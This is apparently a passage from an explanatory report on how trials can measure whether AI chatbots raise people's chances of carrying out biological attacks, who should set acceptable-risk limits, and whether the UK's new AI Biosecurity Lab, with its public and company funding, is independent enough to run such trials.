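A better method starts with the risk that society will accept and works backwards. If the limit were one additional attack per thousand years, and 100 people tried each year, the chatbot could raise each person's chance of success by at most one in 100,000. By the formula above, detecting a rise that small from near zero would take almost 800,000 people in each group, so no trial could show directly that a chatbot stays within such a limit. Trials can measure how much chatbots help with harmless tasks that a fair number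 of people complete. Analysts then have to combine that result with estimates of the number of real attempts and the effect of obstacles the trial left out.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that a consensus on what counts as significant might be useful. Anthropic set numerical limits for its 2025 planning trial, but the control group's score made the upper limit, a ratio, impossible to reach. Companies are well placed to say what their models can do, but not to decide how much risk the public should bear, because a strict limit costs them sales. Governments should make that decision because they answer to the people at risk and may have intelligence about how many people are trying to cause harm. Independent scientists could translate the limit into an outcome for a trial, provided they do it before seeing the results.

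### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that could help with this work. The lab will have £100 million of public money, according to the government's text, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. OpenAI will contribute £100 million in computing power and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits and technical support. Both will give the lab trusted access to their models. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that applies AI to biology, will be research partners.

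The lab's broad mission is to help Britain understand, prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. Hindustan Times describes one of the lab's two main aims as ensuring that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The government's text is less specific, and lists the lab's first tasks as detecting new threats early and developing vaccines and treatments faster, neither of which involves measuring uplift.

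If the lab did take this on, independence could be a bigger obstacle than money. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, less than 2% of the lab's public funding, which Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* converts to $134 million. But up to two-thirds of the lab's announced resources will come from two companies whose models it would be testing.

The AI Security Institute may be better suited to host a trial, since it already evaluates new models and has run its own studies of novices. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that the same announcement included an extra 120 million euros for the institute. That sum is probably in pounds, because the article also appears to have mislabelled the lab's £100 million as euros.
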